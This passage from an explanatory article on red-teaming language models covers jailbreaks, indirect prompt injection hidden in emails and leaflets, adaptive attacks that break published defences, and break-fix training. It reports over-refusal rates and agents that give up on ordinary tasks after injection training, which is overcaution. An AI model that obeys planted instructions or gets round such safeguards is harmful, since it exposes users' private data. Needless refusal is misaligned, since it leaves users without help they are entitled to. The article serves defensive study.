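Suppose the bad part's share is one in a billion and *β* is 7, a value within the range that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Meta's Llama models. The formula then gives about three sentences. If further training makes the bad part a thousand times rarer, the result rises only to about four.

In an experiment on Llama 2, researchers retrained a copy of the model to be disagreeable and fed its sentences to the ordinary, safety-trained version, which turned disagreeable after about three of them. An opening instruction to behave well delayed the change by about one sentence. The experiment illustrates how text in a prompt can shift a safety-trained model's behavior. But disagreeableness is a much milder failure than, for example, explaining how to make a weapon, so the experiment doesn't show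 how easily an attacker could get the worst outputs.

The proof assumes that training hasn't completely removed the bad behaviour, and that the bad part of the model remains distinguishable from the rest however long the prompt becomes. Nobody can separate a real model into these parts to check the second assumption, so Wolf and colleagues used a retrained copy in place of the bad part. The attacker must also be able to enter the whole prompt, and Wolf and colleagues note that a limit on prompt length could in theory protect a model. Conversation can also help the defender, because each refusal becomes part of the text and makes the next refusal more likely.

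Even if a suitable prompt exists, the attacker has to find it. A model could in principle output any string of characters, including a stranger's password. But if the model has never seen the password, an attacker would probably need to know it already to write a prompt that makes the model output it.

If the assumptions hold, training that only makes a behaviour rarer can't prevent an attacker from eliciting it. Such training may make the attack harder, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this, because the formula gives a prompt length that is enough for an attack and a shorter prompt may also work. Wolf and colleagues also found signs that safety training makes bad behaviour easier to distinguish from the model's other behaviour. Their estimate of *β* was about five times as high for the safety-trained Llama 2 as for the version without such training, which by itself would shorten the prompt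 needed.

The theorem doesn't apply to the code around the model, such as the permission check in the pharmacy's refill tool.

### What an attack costs

Microsoft's red team therefore aims to make attacks cost more than they are worth. Suppose a thief can sell a patient's record for $10, and each attempt to trick the assistant costs her 5 cents. If one attempt in 100 works, a record costs her $5 on average and she makes a profit. If repairs reduce that to one in 1,000, a record costs her $50. The patients are then safer even though the attack is still possible, because she will probably look for an easier target.

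But if the wording that cost the thief $50 works on every patient's account, her cost per record soon falls to almost nothing. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Gemini's developer, Google DeepMind, focuses mainly on universal attacks of this kind, which an attacker can prepare cheaply and use on many people at once. For the pharmacy, a repair that stops one reusable attack may be worth more than one that stops a hundred attacks that each work on a single patient.

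### Better results against familiar attacks

*Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes how Microsoft used a break-fix cycle to train its small Phi-3 language models. Developers trained a model on examples of safe behaviour, evaluated it and passed promising versions to a separate red team. The red team posed both as users who simply asked for harmful content and as users who tried known jailbreaks or built up to a request over several messages. The developers then used the red team's findings to guide the next round of training.

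After several rounds, the models gave on average 75 percent fewer harmful responses to a set of the red team's prompts. But the developers had written some training examples to address the risks the red team reported, so the prompts weren't an independent test, and the gain may be smaller against different attacks. In August 2024 the red team tested a newer model in the family, Phi-3.5-MoE, in four languages. It usually refused direct requests and resisted common jailbreaks, but a role-playing strategy spread over several messages still produced violent content, hate speech and fake news in all four languages.

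The finished Phi-3 models also refused between 12 and 26 percent of 250 harmless prompts from a public test of over-refusal. A model can be safe without refusing so many harmless prompts. Meta's Llama 3 refused only 2.4 percent of them, and it refused slightly more of the test's harmful prompts than Phi-3-medium did.

A more recent experiment, *ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), looked for weaknesses in the training process as well as in the model. In a common form of safety training, a separate reward model scores the main model's answers, and training pushes the main model towards high scores. If the reward model gives a harmful answer a good score, more training can make the main model worse. ARES attacks both models, retrains the reward model on the mistakes it finds, and then uses the corrected reward model to retrain the main one.

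The attacking program builds its prompts by combining topics, roles, goals and tactics from a list, and it gradually favours combinations that have worked. In the first round, it found vulnerabilities at a rate of 63.5 percent. After one repair, which took four hours on eight processors, the rate fell to 4.3 percent in a second round. A vulnerability could lie in either model, so these rates do not measure how often a user would have seen a harmful answer.

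Liang and colleagues don't describe a different attacker for the second round, so the same program seems to have searched again with the list that had supplied the training data. This was a harder test than repeating old prompts because the program could adjust its choices to the repaired model, but it couldn't reveal weaknesses that the list didn't cover.

Public test sets provide better evidence that the repair went beyond its own examples. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, the share of safe answers rose from 75 to 95 percent, and on a similar test, StrongREJECT, it rose from 79 to 97 percent. The model scored lower, at 88 and 94 percent, when it was trained on a general safety dataset more than twice the size of the 4,000 examples that ARES generated. So a red team that looks for a particular model's weaknesses can produce more useful training data than a ready-made collection.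 However, nobody had adapted the requests in the public tests to get round the repairs.

The model's refusal rate on harmless requests rose from 7 to 10 percent, even with training data that included examples of harmless requests a cautious model might refuse. Without those examples, the rate was 19 percent, although the model also got its best StrongREJECT score, 99 percent.

Liang and colleagues believe many of the remaining failures are ambiguous cases, and that trying to remove them all would make the model too cautious. This is plausible, but they report no third round that would test it. They tested only single messages on a small model with 1.7 billion weights. They also say ARES isn't designed to stop adversarial suffixes, which are strings of odd-looking text that a program finds by trial and error and adds to a harmful request.

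### Why more attacks can teach less

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a red team that finds more successful prompt injection attacks gives defenders more to learn from. The study used two existing tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Both train a language model to write hidden instructions by rewarding it when an instruction takes control of an agent.

They ran both tools against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on the same 560 practice tasks. PISmith produced 7,132 successful injections and took control of the agent at least once in 69 percent of the tasks. RL-Hammer produced 4,282 and succeeded at least once in 33 percent. The researchers then trained one copy of the agent on each tool's successful injections and tested both copies on 40 new tasks, using three attacks not used in training. Two of these attacks could revise an injection about 250 times based on the agent's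 responses.

The agent trained on the larger collection was easier to hijack. The most successful of the three attacks hijacked it in 19 of the 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the agent trained on RL-Hammer's collection.

The researchers repeated the comparison with a second model and a second training method. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts the tasks and earns a reward if it does what the user wants and ignores the injection. In imitation, it learns to copy what the original agent did when there was no injection. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks the most successful attack hijacked. The last column is for a third collection, which they made with their own tool.

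| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |

Only the first row shows a large gap between RL-Hammer and PISmith. In two of the other rows, the difference is a single task, and in one of those PISmith did better. Even the gap of eight tasks could be luck, since a gap at least that large would occur a little less than one time in ten if the two copies of the agent were equally easy to hijack and the results were independent. The researchers also chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already beaten the undefended Qwen3-4B in them, rather than sampling at random, to spend their computing time on hard cases. The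 results therefore don't measure how often an attacker would succeed in general. They do show that a larger collection of successful attacks doesn't reliably produce a stronger defence.

He and colleagues think that many of the attacks in both collections used the same few techniques in different words. A tool that is rewarded for every success can keep earning rewards with the first technique that works, so it has little incentive to find another. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording, so rephrasing a sentence or adding irrelevant text can satisfy them.

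To check this explanation, the researchers had a language model describe how each successful injection redirected the agent, then reduced the descriptions to a list of basic techniques. Another model scored, from 0 to 1, how well the list explained attacks from other sources. As RL-Hammer collected more attacks against Qwen3-4B, the score for its list levelled off near 0.2, and the score for PISmith's list stagnated or fell. Thousands of additional successes added few techniques that other attackers use. Nobody has compared the second model's judgements with a person's, so the scores are only rough evidence.

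PIPETTE's remedy is an additional reward for novelty:

reward = *S*(1 − *E*)

*S* is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it fails, and *E* is how fully the techniques already on the list explain the attack. A successful attack scores 0.1 if the list explains it almost completely (*E* = 0.9) and 0.8 if it mostly uses something new (*E* = 0.2). The tool regularly updates the list, so a new technique soon stops counting as new and the search has to find others.

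PIPETTE's attacks produced the strongest defence in all four comparisons (last column of the table). Against Qwen3-4B, its score for covering outside attacks reached about 0.6. But PIPETTE also collected the most attacks (8,299 against Qwen3-4B) and sampled them differently from the other tools, so greater variety is a good but unproven explanation for the improvement.

Training against injections can also make an agent worse at its job. Before any training, the Llama agent completed 40 percent of 97 ordinary tasks. After learning by imitation from RL-Hammer's attacks, it completed only 15 percent. An agent that often gives up is hard to hijack, but it isn't useful. PIPETTE addresses this by giving feedback during training on each part of the agent's output, instead of only on the final result. After this training, both agents did at least as well on ordinary tasks as before.

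### Attackers who know the defence

A defender who tests a repair with old attacks learns whether those attacks still work, but a real attacker whose old attacks fail will try something else. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested 12 published defences by adapting their attacks to each one. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12 (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*).

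Three of the 12 defences relied on training a model with examples of known attacks, so they are the closest to a break-fix cycle. One of these, Meta-SecAlign, had a reported attack success rate of 2 percent on a standard set of injections. An automated search that learned from each failure raised the rate to 96 percent. The other two, Circuit Breakers and StruQ, failed in every case the researchers tested.

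This strongly supports the sceptics' view of training on a fixed collection of attacks. It is weaker evidence against repeated cycles, in which defenders look for new attacks after each repair. Nasr and colleagues point out that image recognition models became meaningfully more robust only when their developers generated new attacks throughout training. Even then, the models were protected only against the kinds of attack used in training.

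The study also doesn't measure the resources an attack requires. Nasr and colleagues gave the attackers plenty of computing power to find out whether each defence could be broken at all. A defence that fails under those conditions may still stop an amateur, and they accept that filters can be useful for this. But they don't consider a defence secure if somebody can break it by renting ordinary hardware for a day.

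They also ran a competition in which more than 500 people attacked the defences. On a selection of cases that both the people and the automated search attempted, the search succeeded in 69 percent and the people, taken together, succeeded in all of them. This shows that a product can withstand a good automated search and still have weaknesses that people can find. It doesn't show that a typical person is a better attacker than the program, because many people working on one case have an advantage over a single program.

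Results are hard to compare between studies because the attackers differ in strength. He and colleagues also tested Meta-SecAlign, using a search method from Nasr and colleagues, and hijacked the agent in only 5 of 40 tasks. Differences in the models and tasks may explain some of the gap from 96 percent. He and colleagues also limited the search to about 250 attempts per task and used a small model to write the attacks. They acknowledge that a larger budget might succeed more often.

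The same caution applies to their results for PIPETTE's complete method. The method reduced successful hijackings of the larger Qwen3.6-27B from 28 of the 40 tasks to 2, and of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B from 37 to 4. These are large improvements against that attacker, but the researchers attacked, repaired and retested each model only once. They note that a single pass can't reveal weaknesses that appear only after the repair.

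Defenders may also have to choose between resistance and usefulness. PISmith (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested eight defences and concluded that the best available ones can't resist adaptive attacks while remaining highly useful.

### Loops in commercial products

Google runs adaptive attacks continuously against past, current and future versions of Gemini. In a typical test, instructions hidden in an email succeed if Gemini calls a function that would send the user's private information to the attacker. The attacker doesn't know this information, so the attacking program tests instructions on made-up conversations to find ones that work in many of them.

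Google used the results to train Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues say this kind of training can make a model harder to attack without noticeably reducing its performance on other tasks. They don't consider it enough, because nobody can list every possible attack, so they want protections at every level, from the model through the application to the hardware. They also found that many defences that did well against a fixed set of attacks failed after small changes to those attacks.

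The tests used the model without the extra protections in Google's products, so the results don't show how often an attack on a real user would succeed. Google was also reporting on its own work, though it was unusually frank about the limits of training.

He et al. cite OpenAI's 2025 work on its browser agent, ChatGPT Atlas, as an example of the common industry practice of finding prompt injections automatically and then training the agent to resist them. A browser agent constantly reads text written by strangers, so its developers can't wait for users to report each new attack.

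### How the pharmacy could run its own loop

Only the provider can retrain the model, so the pharmacy mostly fixes problems by changing code, permissions, search and the system prompt. This limits what it can do about hints of self-harm, but it also means that many of its repairs don't depend on how well a model generalises from examples.

The red team should count techniques instead of successful prompts. Suppose testers put hidden instructions in 60 leaflets on a private copy of the site, and 24 of them work. If 20 of those pretend to be a notice from the pharmacy's managers, the testers have found at most five techniques. They should test enough variants of the fake notice to be sure they understand it, then look for something different. ARES provides some evidence for spending extra effort where the first failures occur. The repaired model gave safe answers to 95 percent of HarmBench's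 requests when the program did this, and to 88 percent when it chose its combinations at random. But ARES also limits how much it favours any one choice, so that the search doesn't get stuck.

After a repair, someone who hasn't seen the earlier attacks should do part of the retest. The developers should tell her how the new defence works, since a determined attacker may find out anyway. Nasr and colleagues recommend the same for companies that use human red teams. The old attacks are still useful as regression tests, but the team should report those results separately. Managers learn much more from a report that the site resisted all 24 old injections and two days of new attempts by an outside tester than from one combined success rate.

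Each retest should include ordinary tasks as well as attacks. A filter can stop an injection by discarding the whole leaflet, but the patient doesn't get her answer. In He and colleagues' tests of one type of attack on Qwen3-4B, a filter called PromptGuard reduced successful hijackings from 46 percent to 0.2 percent, but the agent then completed the user's task only 16 percent of the time, half as often as with no defence. The pharmacy should require the assistant to ignore the planted instruction and still tell the patient what the leaflet says about ibuprofen.

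The NCSC advises designing some repairs on the assumption that the next trick will work. He and colleagues also tested CaMeL, a design in which one model plans the agent's actions from the user's request alone, before any outside text is read. A second model reads the outside text but has no tools. Across five types of fixed attack on Qwen3-4B, CaMeL cut the rate of successful hijackings from 33 percent to 1.7 percent without any training on attacks. The agent completed slightly fewer ordinary tasks, 58 percent instead of 62 percent, partly because some tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading a document.

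The button that pharmacy patients press to confirm a refill does a similar job more simply. If testers keep finding tricks that expose a patient's record, the developers should change what the assistant can access before revising its wording again.

When the provider releases a new model, the pharmacy should repeat the attacks along with its other tests. Shi and colleagues found that models better at following instructions are sometimes easier to attack, as Microsoft's red team had suspected of Phi-3. An upgrade that gives patients clearer answers could therefore undo some of the protection gained in earlier rounds, but it would not affect the confirmation button.
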